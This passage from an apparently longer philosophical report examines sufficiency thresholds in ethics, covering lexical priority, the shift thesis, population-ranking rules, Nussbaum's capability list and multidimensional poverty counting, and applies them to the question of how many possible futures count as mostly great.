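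Setting minimums for a future involves the same choice. With five independent scores and a minimum of 0.1 on each, 59% of futures pass, but some of them have almost no freedom. One solution is to set several thresholds and treat the lowest as the most urgent, as Huseby and Yitzhak Benbaji do. Another is to keep the threshold low and let other considerations count above it.

### Absolute priority for people below the line

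Knight accepts two standard revisions to sufficientarianism, which let sufficientarians measure shortfalls and apply any principle they like once everyone has enough. But most of them still give lexical priority to providing enough, or as close to it as possible. Knight calls this excessive and gives four cases against it.

| What the priority overrides | One option | The option that lexical sufficiency requires |
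|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | 200, 99 | 100, 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | ten people at 200, one at 99 | eleven people at 100 |
| Desert | hard workers at 200, idlers at 99 | hard workers at 100, idlers at 200 |
| Fair shares above the line | 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 |

In the first case, one person gives up 100 units so that another can gain 1. In the second, the verdict would be the same if the ten were ten billion. The third assumes that the hard workers deserve 200 units and the idlers 90. The fourth, which Knight believes is new, doesn't involve waste, since the totals are 499 and 500. An egalitarian principle for people above the line doesn't help here, because it doesn't apply until everyone has enough.

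Crisp replies to the first case that only nontrivial benefits have absolute priority, and one unit may be trivial. But then there must be some size at which a slight increase takes a benefit from counting for almost nothing to outweighing everything above the line, so the reply only moves the sudden jump in priority. Theorists who set a separate minimum for each of several goods face such a jump for every good.

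Crisp and Huseby also object to weighing benefits above the line against benefits below it, because enough small pleasures might then outweigh one person's agony. In a well-known example, a man is suffering electric shocks in a transmitter room, and stopping them would interrupt the World Cup final for a vast audience. Most people would stop the shocks. Knight answers with the example of a new airport terminal that would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but would probably cause a handful of serious injuries during construction. Knight would build it, and suspects that the first example sways us partly because we can picture the victim.

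The airport case involves a small risk to each of many workers, so a sufficientarian might accept that risk and still refuse to impose a certain loss. But Knight's first case in the table doesn't depend on the airport case. It involves only two people and doesn't rely on many small benefits outweighing a large one. I find it the most damaging of the four.

Knight proposes giving people below the line extra weight instead of absolute priority. Suppose each unit up to 100 counts w times as much as a unit above 100. Then (200, 99) is worth 199w + 100 and (100, 100) is worth 200w, so the second is better whenever w is more than 100. At Knight's illustrative weight of 101, the second is still better, by 20,200 to 20,199. At a weight of 10, the first is better, by 2,090 to 2,000. Giving up lexical priority therefore avoids the objection only if the weight is moderate, and someone has to justify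 the figure. The lexical view needs no such figure, which Knight counts in its favour.

### The shift at the threshold

In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) keeps the positive thesis and replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis. On this view, the marginal weight of our reasons to benefit people has "a discontinuity in the rate of change" at the point where they have enough.

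Let x be how much a person has, and let W(x) be the weight of our reasons to give them one more unit. For a prioritarian who values a life at √x, W(x) is 1/(2√x), which falls as x rises and has a slope that changes gradually. On a shift view, the slope of W changes abruptly at the threshold. W itself may drop there too, but it doesn't have to.

Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, describes two ways this can happen. The first involves a satiable reason, one that can be completely satisfied. For example, your need for a bus ticket is a reason to give you money only until you have the fare. If a satiable reason has weight 8 until x reaches 5, and another reason always has weight 2, the total weight drops from 10 to 2 at that threshold.

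The second way needs no satiable reason. Shields imagines one reason that always has weight 5 and another that weakens as people get more. Suppose the weakening reason has weight 10 − x, where x is how much people have. It is the stronger reason until x = 5, after which the constant reason is stronger. The weight of the stronger reason therefore falls steadily from 10 to 5 and then stays at 5. Its slope changes abruptly from −1 to 0 at x = 5, though the weight itself never jumps.

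This second kind of shift avoids one of Casal's complaints, that people at the threshold "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". Timmer replies more generally that any theory with strict priorities produces such drops. Rawls, for example, puts basic liberties before equal opportunity, so a person whose liberties are secure loses priority to anyone whose liberties are not. Sufficientarians are therefore not alone in facing this objection, but critics of lexical priority reject Rawls's version too.

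### Is this still sufficientarianism?

In 2017 *Law, Ethics and Philosophy* published a set of responses to Shields's *Just Enough* (2016), several of which discuss whether sufficientarianism is still distinctive without the negative thesis.

Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, considers the shift thesis distinct but incomplete. According to the thesis, something changes at the threshold, but deciding how to share benefits above it takes a second principle, which might be equality. Vandamme distinguishes people who are indifferent to inequality above the threshold, because they see no injustice in it, from agnostics, who withhold judgement, and counts Shields among the agnostics. Shields accepts that the view is partial but denies that this is a fault, since a sufficiency principle can only be part of a full theory of justice.

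Nielsen goes further, arguing that the view has trouble whether or not sufficiency has absolute priority. If the reason to bring people up to the line competes with other reasons, then with a line at 2, a responsible person at 3 might get help before a reckless person at 1.5. This would abandon the conviction that having enough comes first. If sufficiency instead has absolute priority, the view is hard to tell apart from the egalitarianism of a pluralist such as Larry Temkin. With the line at 5, it also prefers a world with all six groups at 5 to one with five groups at 1,000 and one at 3. Shields had criticized other sufficientarians for the same verdict.

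Shields takes the first option and does not find lexical priority plausible. Shields adds that if only absolute versions of a view counted as that view, every egalitarian would have to favour making the rich poorer even when nobody gains.

Nielsen would rather distrust the numbers than give up the negative thesis. If level 5 already includes a secure income, a good home, health and an autonomous life, Nielsen argues, it is hard to imagine a life with two hundred times as much welfare. Shields replies that the negative thesis implies that such gaps wouldn't matter even if they were possible, so denying that they are possible doesn't defend it. I think Shields is right about the logic, but Nielsen gives a good reason not to rely on intuitions about lives at level 1,000.

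Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, examines Shields's most specific shift principle, which says that everyone should have enough autonomy to form beliefs and act freely. Huseby argues that if a person can be fully autonomous, a threshold set at that point seems to leave nothing above it, so the principle becomes one with an upper limit again. If the threshold is lower, Shields has to say where it is. Shields answers that autonomy can fully satisfy one reason, our interest in being free, while more of it might still make people happier. This explains how a shift could occur but leaves the threshold vague, which Shields considers acceptable in a moral principle.

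Huseby also reports Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts and that Shields's view is a minimal version of it, with only one. Strictly, a smooth curve such as √x has no shifts. But a smooth curve that bends sharply near the threshold would support almost the same choices as a curve with a shift, so it would take a reason to care about that particular level, rather than the shape of the curve, to make Shields's view distinctive.

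Timmer builds this into a new definition. A view is sufficientarian if it divides a good into at least two ranges, gives benefits in some ranges priority over benefits in others for non-instrumental reasons, and gives the lower range the higher priority. The priority can be lexical or weighted. Rawls's ordering doesn't qualify, because liberty and income are different goods. Prioritarianism doesn't qualify either, because it treats no range as special. Temkin's view does, because it gives some special weight to urgent need. Timmer is willing to call someone with this view a sufficientarian for whom sufficiency plays a minor role.

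Whether a view counts as sufficientarian matters less for judging futures than how much its priorities shift at the threshold. Timmer's definition includes views on which meeting the minimum overrides everything else and views on which it gets only slight extra weight, and these can lead to very different estimates of how many futures are good.

### A shift on each dimension of a future

The calculations here are new and apply the shift to Forethought's toy model with five independent scores. In that model, about 1.5% of futures are mostly great under plain multiplication.

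Instead of multiplying the scores directly, first convert each one. A score of 0.2, the minimum, becomes 0.9, and higher scores rise slowly from there:

f(x) = 0.9 + 0.125(x − 0.2) for x ≥ 0.2, so that f(1) = 1.

A future's value is then the product of its five converted scores. A future that only just meets every minimum is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The maximum is 1, so every future that meets all five minimums has at least 59% of the maximum value and is mostly great. About 33% of futures (0.8⁵) meet all five, so at least that share is mostly great.

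The exact share depends on how a dimension counts when it falls below its minimum. If it counts as 0, the share is 33%. If its converted score instead falls steadily from 0.9 to 0, the share is about 49%, because some near misses also qualify. In this second version, a small improvement just below the minimum raises a dimension's converted score 36 times as much as the same improvement just above it.

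The second version also avoids some of the problems with pass/fail minimums. Of the three futures described earlier, Even (0.6 on everything) is worth 0.77 and Bare (0.5 on everything) is worth 0.72, so improvements above the minimum still count. Lopsided, which scores 0.1 on the absence of extreme suffering, is worth 0.43 and just misses being mostly great. The minimum also doesn't have absolute priority, since a future with one score of 0.19 and four perfect scores is worth 0.86, while a future that scores 0.2 on everything is worth 0.59.

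So a theory can drop the negative thesis and still make good futures a wide target. But the shift thesis alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that a score of 0.2 converts to only 0.4, and that the slope then falls from 2 to 0.75. Despite this clear shift, a future that just meets all five minimums is worth only 0.01. The target is wide only because each dimension is assumed to have delivered 90% of its possible contribution by the time it reaches its minimum. With five dimensions, that figure must be at least 87% for the guarantee to hold.

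It also depends on how many dimensions there are. A future that just meets every minimum is worth 0.53 of the maximum with six dimensions, but 0.48, less than half, with seven. (The guarantee holds for up to eight dimensions if the comparison is with the best feasible future, taken as the 99.9th percentile, which is worth somewhat less than the maximum.) The share of futures that meet every minimum also falls, from 33% with five dimensions to 21% with seven. As with pass/fail minimums, this share is smaller when the minimums are higher and larger when scores rise and fall together.

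The 90% figure is easier to believe for some dimensions than for others. Freedom from hunger is satiable, so most of its value could plausibly come early. The figure is harder to believe for total happiness, because there can always be more of it. If happiness counts in proportion to its score, with no shift, while the other four dimensions keep their shifts, the share of futures that are mostly great falls from about 49% to about 23%.

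## How can a sufficiency rule rank whole populations?

The sufficiency principles discussed so far are for distributing benefits among a fixed group of people. But futures differ in who exists and how many, so ranking them also requires deciding whether a hundred billion good lives are better than ten billion excellent ones, and whether one extra life makes a future better or worse. Comparing average wellbeing is a poor way to rank futures, because in a world where everyone suffers terribly, adding people who suffer slightly less would raise the average and so count as an improvement.

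### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Formal work on these questions usually gives a welfare score of 0 to a neutral life, one as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. A life above 0 is worth living. The simplest rule ranks populations by total welfare, but the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that this leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. By this rule, however wonderful the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. For example, ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, while 1,001 people at 1 have a total of 1,001.

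One response is to set a critical level, the welfare at which an extra life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and to add up how far each person is above or below it. With a critical level of 5, each person at 1 contributes −4, so no number of them can outweigh the ten people at 100. But adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can then be better than adding people whose lives are worth living, a problem Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. One new person at −5 contributes −10 and three new people at 1 together contribute −12, so adding the person who suffers ranks as better. No critical level avoids both problems.

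### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

A sufficiency threshold might help us rank populations, but we first need a rule that uses it. Suppose the threshold is 10 and three people could end up in any of three situations.

| | Welfare | Number with enough | Sum of squared shortfalls | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10, 10, 1 | 2 | 81 | 21 |
| Near | 9, 8, 8 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Star | 40, 7, 5 | 1 | 34 | 52 |

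Majority ranks first if we count the people who have enough, Near if we add up shortfalls, and Star if we add up welfare.

Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, prove that for a fixed population whose welfare runs from 0 to 1, only the counting rule satisfies all four of their axioms. Under two standard axioms, raising people's welfare never makes things worse, and people whose welfare is the same under both options don't affect the comparison. The third requires that there be a welfare level where having everyone exactly at it is better than having one person below it and all the others at any common level, however high.

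The fourth axiom, absolute individual improvement, is much harsher. If one option is better than another, it must remain at least as good after someone in it is raised to the maximum, whatever that person gets in the other option. Suppose (0.9, 0.2) is better than (0.1, 0.4), as it is on the counting rule with a threshold of 0.5. Then (1, 0.2) must be at least as good as (0.95, 0.4), even though it gives the first person only 0.05 more and the second person 0.2 less. Alcantud and colleagues don't recommend the rule, and they note that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable has a reason to reject the rule.

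The counting rule gives even worse results when the number of people can change. In a commentary on Torbjörn Tännsjö's book *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, Zameska points out that with a threshold of 10, the rule treats (−5, −5, 10) and (−5, −5, −5, −5, 10) as equally good, although the second contains two more people with terrible lives. The rule also ranks a population with one person at 11 and many people in torment above a population of three people at 9.

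Zameska would instead minimise the number of people below the line, then how far below it they are, and only then count gains above it. With a fixed population, this matches the counting rule except that it breaks ties. It therefore has the same problem of inverted priority, even in Richard Arneson's extreme version, where moving one person just over the line comes before greatly improving millions of hellish lives that would stay below it. Zameska accepts this because the alternatives have trouble with a case from Yitzhak Benbaji, where we can either cure one of 100,000 young people with a deadly disease or give all of them one very pleasant day before they die. Rules that let small benefits add up imply that we should choose the pleasant day if there are enough patients.

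In *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) propose rules that rank populations first by the shortfalls of people below the line. Each of these people gets a score that grows faster than the shortfall, such as its square, and the population with the smaller sum is better no matter how well everyone else is doing. Gains above the line only break ties. Near therefore ranks above Star, and would still do so if Star's richest person had 4,000 instead of 40. But a version of Star whose richest person had 60 would rank above the original, because the shortfalls in the two are equal.

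Their family also includes rules that add a fixed penalty for each person below the line. In the three-person example, any penalty above 47 produces the same order as counting the people below the line, and as the penalty grows without limit the rules approach Frankfurt's aim of maximising the number of people who have enough. However, these rules can rank a sensible transfer as a change for the worse. Moving one unit from a person at 10 to a person at 2 reduces the squared shortfalls from 64 to 50, but it also puts a second person below the line. With a penalty of 20 per person, the total therefore rises from 84 to 90. Bossert and colleagues prove that every positive penalty rules out some transfers of this kind.

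### Absolute priority and the critical level

All the rules in this family satisfy an axiom called absolute priority. It divides each population into a lower group, the people below the threshold, and an upper group, the people at or above it. If the first population's lower group is better than the second's, the first population is better overall, regardless of the upper groups. If the lower groups are equally good, the ranking of the upper groups determines the overall ranking.

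This axiom restricts where the critical level can be. Suppose it were 6, below the threshold of 10, and start with one person at 3. By definition, adding someone at the critical level leaves a population equally good, so (3, 6) is as good as (3). Strong Pareto, the principle that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody, implies that (3, 8) is better than (3, 6), and therefore better than (3). Everyone in (3, 8) and (3) is below the threshold, so absolute priority implies that (3, 8) remains better whatever people with enough we add to each side. If we add one person at 15 to the first and two people at 12 and 15 to the second, (3, 8, 15) must be better than (3, 12, 15). This contradicts strong Pareto, because the only difference is that the second person has 12 instead of 8.

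The same contradiction arises for any constant critical level below the threshold. A view that combines absolute priority, strong Pareto and a constant critical level must therefore set that level at or above the threshold. The simplest version, critical-level sufficientarianism, sets it at the threshold.

Bossert and colleagues then work out which of their rules avoid the two unwelcome conclusions.

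| Threshold | Critical level | Repugnant conclusion | Sadistic conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above neutral | At or above the threshold | avoided | follows |
| Neutral | Neutral | follows | avoided |
| Neutral | Above neutral | avoided | avoided |

(A threshold below neutral never avoids both.)

With a threshold of 10, people at 1 have shortfalls, so no number of them can be better than ten people at 100. The sadistic conclusion follows for the same reason. Adding one person at −5 raises the sum of squared shortfalls by 225, while adding 226 people at 9 raises it by 226. The rule therefore ranks adding one person whose life is worse than nothing above adding 226 people who almost have enough. Zameska's rule is more extreme, since it ranks adding one person at −1,000 above adding two at 9.

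Only the last row avoids both conclusions. Its threshold is 0, so every life worse than nothing falls below the threshold and every life worth living is above it. Giving absolute priority to lives below the threshold therefore rules out the sadistic conclusion. The higher critical level rules out the repugnant conclusion because lives barely worth living count against a population when the rule breaks ties.

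That improves on ordinary critical-level views, which can't avoid both, but it leaves "enough" meaning very little. A person can be hungry, isolated and often in pain and still have a life slightly better than nothing. Bossert and colleagues associate the threshold with fundamental human needs, which would put it well above 0. And if the critical level is 20, adding a happy person at level 15 to a world where everyone has enough makes that world worse.

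Keeping the threshold above neutral leaves a milder version of the repugnant conclusion. If the threshold and critical level are both 10, a large enough population at 10.1 is better than any given population at 1,000. Zameska isn't troubled by this kind of result, since a world where everyone has a decent life isn't repugnant even if no life is extraordinary. How convincing this is depends on the threshold, because one that only just excludes misery doesn't guarantee a decent life.

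Population size causes a more serious problem when ranking whole futures with these rules. If one person in a billion falls slightly short of having enough in the common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, about a hundred people are below the line. Absolute priority then ranks this future below a world containing a single person who barely has enough, because that world has no shortfall. Every additional life is another chance for someone to fall short, so bigger and longer-lasting civilisations find it harder to rank highly. Giving people below the line extra weight instead of absolute priority would avoid this, but such a rule would no longer belong to this family.

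### A threshold between populations

In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) use "threshold" to mean the margin by which one population's value must exceed another's before the rule ranks it higher. This differs from the sufficientarian threshold, which is the point where a person has enough.

Each population gets a value V, the sum of everyone's welfare measured from the critical level. If two populations differ in size by k people, then

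the first is at least as good as the second if V₁ − V₂ ≥ h(k),

where h(k) is the margin and h(0) = 0. Some versions require the difference to exceed the margin instead of just reaching it. If neither population is ahead by enough, they are unranked, so neither is better and they aren't equally good either. When the sizes match, the margin disappears and the rule just compares total welfare. An extra unit for someone at 1,000 then counts exactly as much as an extra unit for someone in misery, which no sufficientarian would accept.

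Suppose the critical level is 5 and the margin is 5 for each person by which the populations differ in size. Adding someone at 10 or above makes a population better, and adding someone at 0 or below makes it worse. Adding someone in between leaves the two populations unranked. This rule avoids the repugnant and sadistic conclusions and satisfies Parfit's mere-addition principle, that adding people with lives worth living never makes a population worse.

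A sufficiency rule handles whole populations largely by leaving them unranked. Ten people at 100 are better than 1,000 people at 1, but once the larger group passes 1,000, the rule no longer ranks the smaller group higher. The larger group never becomes better, so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow, but many people would still want to call the ten excellent lives better. The rule also doesn't rank the earlier options of adding one person at −5 and adding 226 people at 9, because the second is ahead by only 914 and needs a margin of 1,125.

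Smaller margins bring the old problems back. If the critical level is 0, the margin has to keep growing at least in proportion to the difference in population size. Bossert and colleagues state a condition that would allow a fixed margin in this case, but a fixed margin doesn't avoid the problems. With a margin of 50, for instance, 1,050 people at 1 are better than ten people at 100, and for any population, a large enough population of barely good lives is better.

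Gaps in the ranking matter a great deal for long-term futures, whose populations could differ by many billions. Forethought's scale requires every pair of gambles to be comparable. If a rule leaves some populations unranked, we can't always use it to tell whether a future has at least half the value of the best one.

### Who decides what is enough?

Most of the rules for ranking lives take the threshold as given. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga treat it as an outside input, like a poverty line, and Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani's axioms imply that a threshold exists but don't determine where it is. Arneson objects that there may be no right place for it. One candidate for what matters is people's capacity for meaningful agency, but that capacity comes in degrees, and no particular degree obviously has special moral importance.

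Timmer replies that a threshold can have a role in a theory of justice without being a fact about the world or human nature. On this "political" reading, a society can adopt a threshold for good reasons even if it couldn't have discovered one. According to Basili and colleagues, Timmer proposes that a society should choose the threshold through fair democratic procedures. Basili and colleagues contrast this with Crisp's impartial spectator and with Nicole Hassoun's suggestion of relying on the judgement of a reasonable, free and caring person.

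In their July 2026 paper on grading rules, Basili and colleagues examine whether people could vote on what counts as enough without being rewarded for dishonesty. Each voter proposes a list of alternative minimum bundles. Under simple majority rule, a bundle counts as enough if it is enough under more than half of the proposals. They prove that if the number of voters is odd, nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their view. The proof assumes that each voter likes their own proposal best and never prefers another proposal to one that lies between it and their own.

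With a single good, majority rule picks the median proposal. If five voters propose 2, 4, 5, 8 and 20, the threshold is 5, and it stays at 5 if the last voter asks for 100 instead. If the proposals were averaged, that change would raise the threshold from 7.8 to 23.8. Basili and colleagues suggest giving a chairperson a second vote when the number of voters is even, and point out that the same procedure can choose several thresholds. That could be useful for views with more than one threshold. Timmer, for example, defends a deprivation threshold and a higher affluence threshold in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, and gives freedom from deprivation lexical priority in some cases but only extra weight in others.

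A vote that nobody can manipulate may still choose a bad threshold, and most of the people who will live under a long-term threshold don't exist yet, so they can't vote on it. If voters adopt the shortfalls-first rule and set the threshold anywhere above a neutral life, they also accept the sadistic conclusion.

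## What happens when every item on a list has its own minimum?

The rules for ranking populations give each life one score and one threshold. But a single score doesn't show that a person has plenty of food but no political rights, or good health but no education. The alternative is to list the things a person needs and set a minimum for each. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up the best-known list of this kind, and the United Nations uses a similar structure to measure poverty.

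### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The capability approach, which Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed, judges a society by what each person is able to do and be, rather than by what people actually do. In one of Sen's examples, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. A capability depends on both the person and her surroundings. Someone who has learned to argue well about politics still can't speak freely if the government silences its critics.

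Nussbaum (2011), in *The Central Capabilities*, commits herself to a fixed list of capabilities and a threshold for each, while Sen commits himself to neither. The ten capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that respect for human dignity requires a society to bring every citizen above an ample threshold in all ten, and that a society that fails to do so in even one is not fully just, however rich it is.

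This is a conjunctive test, but Nussbaum uses it to support weaker conclusions than those of a pass/fail model of the future. Her theory deliberately avoids assessing how good life in a society is overall, so it doesn't imply that all just societies are equally good or that an unjust one is worthless.

Nussbaum's main reason for refusing trade-offs is that the capabilities differ in kind, so no single scale can measure them without distortion. Each also needs its own form of protection, and a country can't meet people's need for one by giving them money or a great deal of another. If a government violates a woman's constitutional right to practise her religion, she has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure. The amount people would pay for something also doesn't show whether they are entitled to it. Nussbaum (2003) points out in *Capabilities as Fundamental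 Entitlements* that motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet and many citizens might pay little for the vote, yet only the vote is a basic entitlement.

These arguments show that having plenty of other goods doesn't cancel a person's claim, but not that nothing could make up for the loss in the value of her life. A woman who can't practise her religion may still be much better off than one who can practise it but is starving. Someone who wants to rank futures by their value needs a further argument that the goods don't compensate for one another, and that argument can't come from a theory that avoids overall rankings.

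### When minimums conflict

Sometimes a society can't meet two minimums at once. Nussbaum's example is poor parents in the Indian state of Gujarat, who may feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family needs their wages to survive. She allows that a society may have to set priorities for a time, but she still regards neglecting one capability to promote the others as a failure of justice. She calls such choices tragic because, whatever the parents do, somebody goes without something they are owed.

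On this view, the conflict doesn't lower either minimum. The remedy is to change the circumstances, for example with free school meals that replace part of what a child would have earned. This works when the conflict comes from poverty, but not when two goods conflict at every level of wealth, like the security and privacy scores that always added up to 1 in the earlier calculation.

One person's surplus can also push another person below a minimum. Nussbaum argues that when rich people are free to make large campaign donations, everyone else's vote is worth less, so a just society has to limit some freedoms to protect others. That suggests setting maximums as well as minimums. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term "limitarianism" for the view that nobody should have too much. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, argues that anyone who accepts a minimum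 has good reasons to accept a maximum too. If ten people share 30 units of a resource and each is entitled to at least 2, nobody can justifiably hold more than 12, because the other nine need 18.

A ceiling of this kind adds no requirement beyond the floors, so it doesn't make good futures any rarer. But a ceiling that matters for its own sake does make them rarer. If each of five independent scores in the toy model has to lie between 0.2 and 0.9, 17% of futures pass, compared with 33% with only the floor.

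### From non-substitution to a minimum bundle

*Haves and Have-Nots*, by Chambers and Ye, works out what a ban on substitution implies for ranking whole societies. It sets conditions on how to rank allocations, each of which gives every person a bundle of goods. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It can't depend on who gets which bundle, and people whose bundles are the same in both allocations can't affect the comparison.

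The remaining condition, sufficientarian judgment, is much stronger. If everyone starts with the same bundle and changing Alice's bundle makes society worse, then no change to Bob's bundle can improve on the result.

These conditions allow only two grades of bundle. Suppose there were three (good, middling and bad) and everyone had a middling one. Giving Alice a bad bundle would make society worse. Then giving Bob a good one would make it better, since Alice's unchanged bundle can't affect that comparison. But sufficientarian judgment rules out this improvement. Every bundle must therefore count as either enough or not enough, and one allocation is better than another if more people in it have enough.

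So far, "enough" could still mean plenty of water or plenty of food. The non-substitution axiom excludes this. Informally, if taking some of one good away from a person makes society worse, giving her more of another good can't restore what society has lost. For the formal version, take two bundles a and b, and let a ∧ b be the bundle that contains the smaller amount of each good. Then

if replacing a person's a with a ∧ b makes society worse, replacing it with b also makes society worse.

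Suppose that 50 litres of clean water and two meals a day are enough for anyone, and that 20 litres and three meals are also enough. Then 20 litres and two meals, the smaller amount of each, must be enough too. If they were not, moving someone from 50 litres and two meals to 20 litres and two meals would make society worse, but moving her to 20 litres and three meals would not. The third meal would then make up for the lost water, which the axiom forbids.

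The same reasoning applies to any two bundles that are enough. If more of a good never makes things worse, and a technical continuity condition holds, there is a smallest sufficient bundle. A person then has enough exactly when she has at least as much of every good as that bundle contains. If the bundle is 20 litres and two meals, someone with 200 litres and one meal doesn't have enough, and neither does someone with 19 litres and six meals. Giving the second person one more litre raises the number of people with enough, while giving the first another hundred litres doesn't change it. Like other counting rules, this one has the problem of inverted priority.

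### How researchers count shortfalls

Anyone who measures poverty with several indicators has to decide how many shortfalls make a person poor. The Alkire-Foster method, named after the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, uses two kinds of cutoff. The first is a minimum for each indicator, and a person below it is deprived in that indicator. Researchers then add up the weights of the indicators in which she is deprived. The second cutoff sets how high this total must be for her to count as poor.

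Under the union rule, a person counts as poor if they fall short on any indicator, while under the intersection rule they must fall short on all of them. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, compares these rules with one in between, using four invented people and four equally weighted indicators.

| | Falls short on | Score | Union | At least half | Intersection |
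|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | nothing | 0 | not poor | not poor | not poor |
| Person 2 | income, sanitation | 0.5 | poor | poor | not poor |
| Person 3 | income, schooling, nutrition, sanitation | 1 | poor | poor | poor |
| Person 4 | schooling | 0.25 | poor | not poor | not poor |
| Number of poor people | | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Person 4 has the highest income of the four but only one year of schooling. Doubling that income wouldn't change the result under any of these rules, because amounts above a cutoff don't count. But the intermediate rule allows a weaker kind of compensation, since meeting the other three minimums makes up for Person 4's shortfall in schooling.

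Nussbaum's test works like the union rule. Alkire and Foster (2009) write in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* that this rule could be right if every shortfall were a terrible human rights abuse. But with a long list, it often classes most of the population as poor, including people whom many would not consider poor. The intersection rule has the opposite fault, since it doesn't count someone who lacks everything except good health as poor.

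The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with researchers at Oxford, uses a rule in between. A person counts as poor if the weights of the indicators on which she falls short add up to at least a third. The two health and two education indicators each have a weight of 1/6, and the six indicators of living standards, including electricity, drinking water and cooking fuel, each have a weight of 1/18. A person who falls short only on living standards therefore counts as poor if she lacks all six, but not if she lacks five.

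By this measure, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9%, are poor, according to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026). The number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010, by 51.5 million people on a like-for-like basis, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). However, 15.8 million of that increase comes from updated population estimates in countries without new surveys.

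*Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* argues that the weights in such an index don't reliably show how important each dimension is. Suppose three indicators have weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the second cutoff is 50%. Any two shortfalls then make a person poor and no single one does, just as if the weights were equal. The paper recommends looking instead at the minimal combinations of shortfalls that make someone poor. The global index has 87 of them: 6 pairs of health or education indicators, 80 combinations of one such indicator with three living standards, and the full set of six living standards.

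### How finely to divide a list

In the toy model, splitting an item such as freedom into several lowered the chance of meeting every minimum, unless the parts rose and fell together. For example, if five independent minimums each have a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is 59%. Splitting one of them into three independent minimums, each also with a 90% chance, lowers the chance of meeting them all to 48%.

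The pass rate for Nussbaum's list depends heavily on how its items are counted. If a person has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten minimums, the chance of meeting all ten is 35%. But Nussbaum divides affiliation and control over one's environment into two parts each, and counting those parts separately makes twelve items and lowers the rate to 28%. Other items could be divided further. Bodily integrity, for example, includes free movement, safety from assault and choice about reproduction. If the list were divided into thirty requirements, the pass rate would be 4%.

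Splitting an item makes the test harder only if its parts could previously make up for one another. If three freedoms have independent scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, their average reaches 0.5 in half of all futures, but all three reach 0.5 in only one future in eight. If "freedom" already required free speech, free movement and freedom of conscience, splitting it adds no hurdle, because it already contained three minimums and its original 90% should have reflected them.

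How finely to divide a list therefore depends largely on which goods can compensate for which. Chambers and Ye's axiom offers a way to decide, since they say it makes sense for food and clean water but less sense for broccoli and cauliflower. If a list required a minimum of each vegetable, a well-nourished person who ate only one of them would fall short. By the same test, speech and movement probably need separate minimums, because freedom to travel doesn't make up for being unable to speak freely, while chess and football can share Nussbaum's heading of play. Even applied honestly, the test could produce a long list of minimums that are hard to meet all at once.

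### Making a long list less demanding

A list can also require most of its items instead of all. If each of ten independent items has a 90% chance of being met, 35% of futures meet all ten, 74% meet at least nine and 93% meet at least eight. The length of the list matters much less under this kind of rule. With twenty items, 96% of futures meet at least sixteen, but only 12% meet all twenty. Alkire and Foster suggest that evidence might justify such a rule if it showed that people who enjoyed six functionings (the things they actually do or are) tended not to value a seventh. One shortfall might then not be enough to make someone poor.

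The danger of permitting one failure is that it could be slavery. Giving an item enough weight can prevent this. Alkire and colleagues note that if an indicator's weight is at least as high as the second cutoff, missing that indicator alone makes a person poor. A list for futures could similarly require two essential items and any seven of the other eight. If each item were met independently in 90% of futures, 66% of futures would pass.

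Another option is to give partial credit for the minimums a poor person meets. The Alkire-Foster method's main index does this by multiplying the share of people who are poor by the average share of indicators on which they fall short. In the four-person example with a cutoff of half, two of the four are poor and they fall short on an average of 75% of the indicators, so the index is 0.375. If Person 3 gets adequate sanitation, the index falls to 0.3125, but a pure headcount doesn't change because two people are still poor.

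Partial credit can also keep a longer list from distorting the result. The global index divides living standards into six indicators, but together they have a third of the total weight, the same as health. If that share stayed fixed, adding a seventh indicator wouldn't make living standards matter more, but it would make each indicator matter less. A person who lacks only clean drinking water already scores just 1/18, and if a list divided the weight of freedom among twenty parts, slavery might count as only one of them. Weighted lists work better when the items are roughly equally important.

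The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit pay more attention to how the items affect one another. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they call a functioning fertile if securing it tends to secure others, and a disadvantage corrosive if it tends to cause further disadvantages. Nussbaum describes a similar pattern when she defends including play on her list. Many women come home from a job to do all the housework and care, which leaves them less able to find better work, take part in politics, look after their health or keep up friendships.

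Fertile goods can considerably improve the chance of passing a test that requires meeting every minimum. Suppose a society already meets the minimum for education and has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the other nine. Its chance of meeting all ten is 13%. Guaranteeing one of the nine raises that to 17%. But if better education raised the chance for each of the nine from 80% to 85%, the overall chance would be 23%. Education above the minimum can therefore help to remove a shortfall in health, even though the test doesn't let it compensate for one. Which goods are fertile is an empirical question, and the answer could be different in a world where machines do most of the work.

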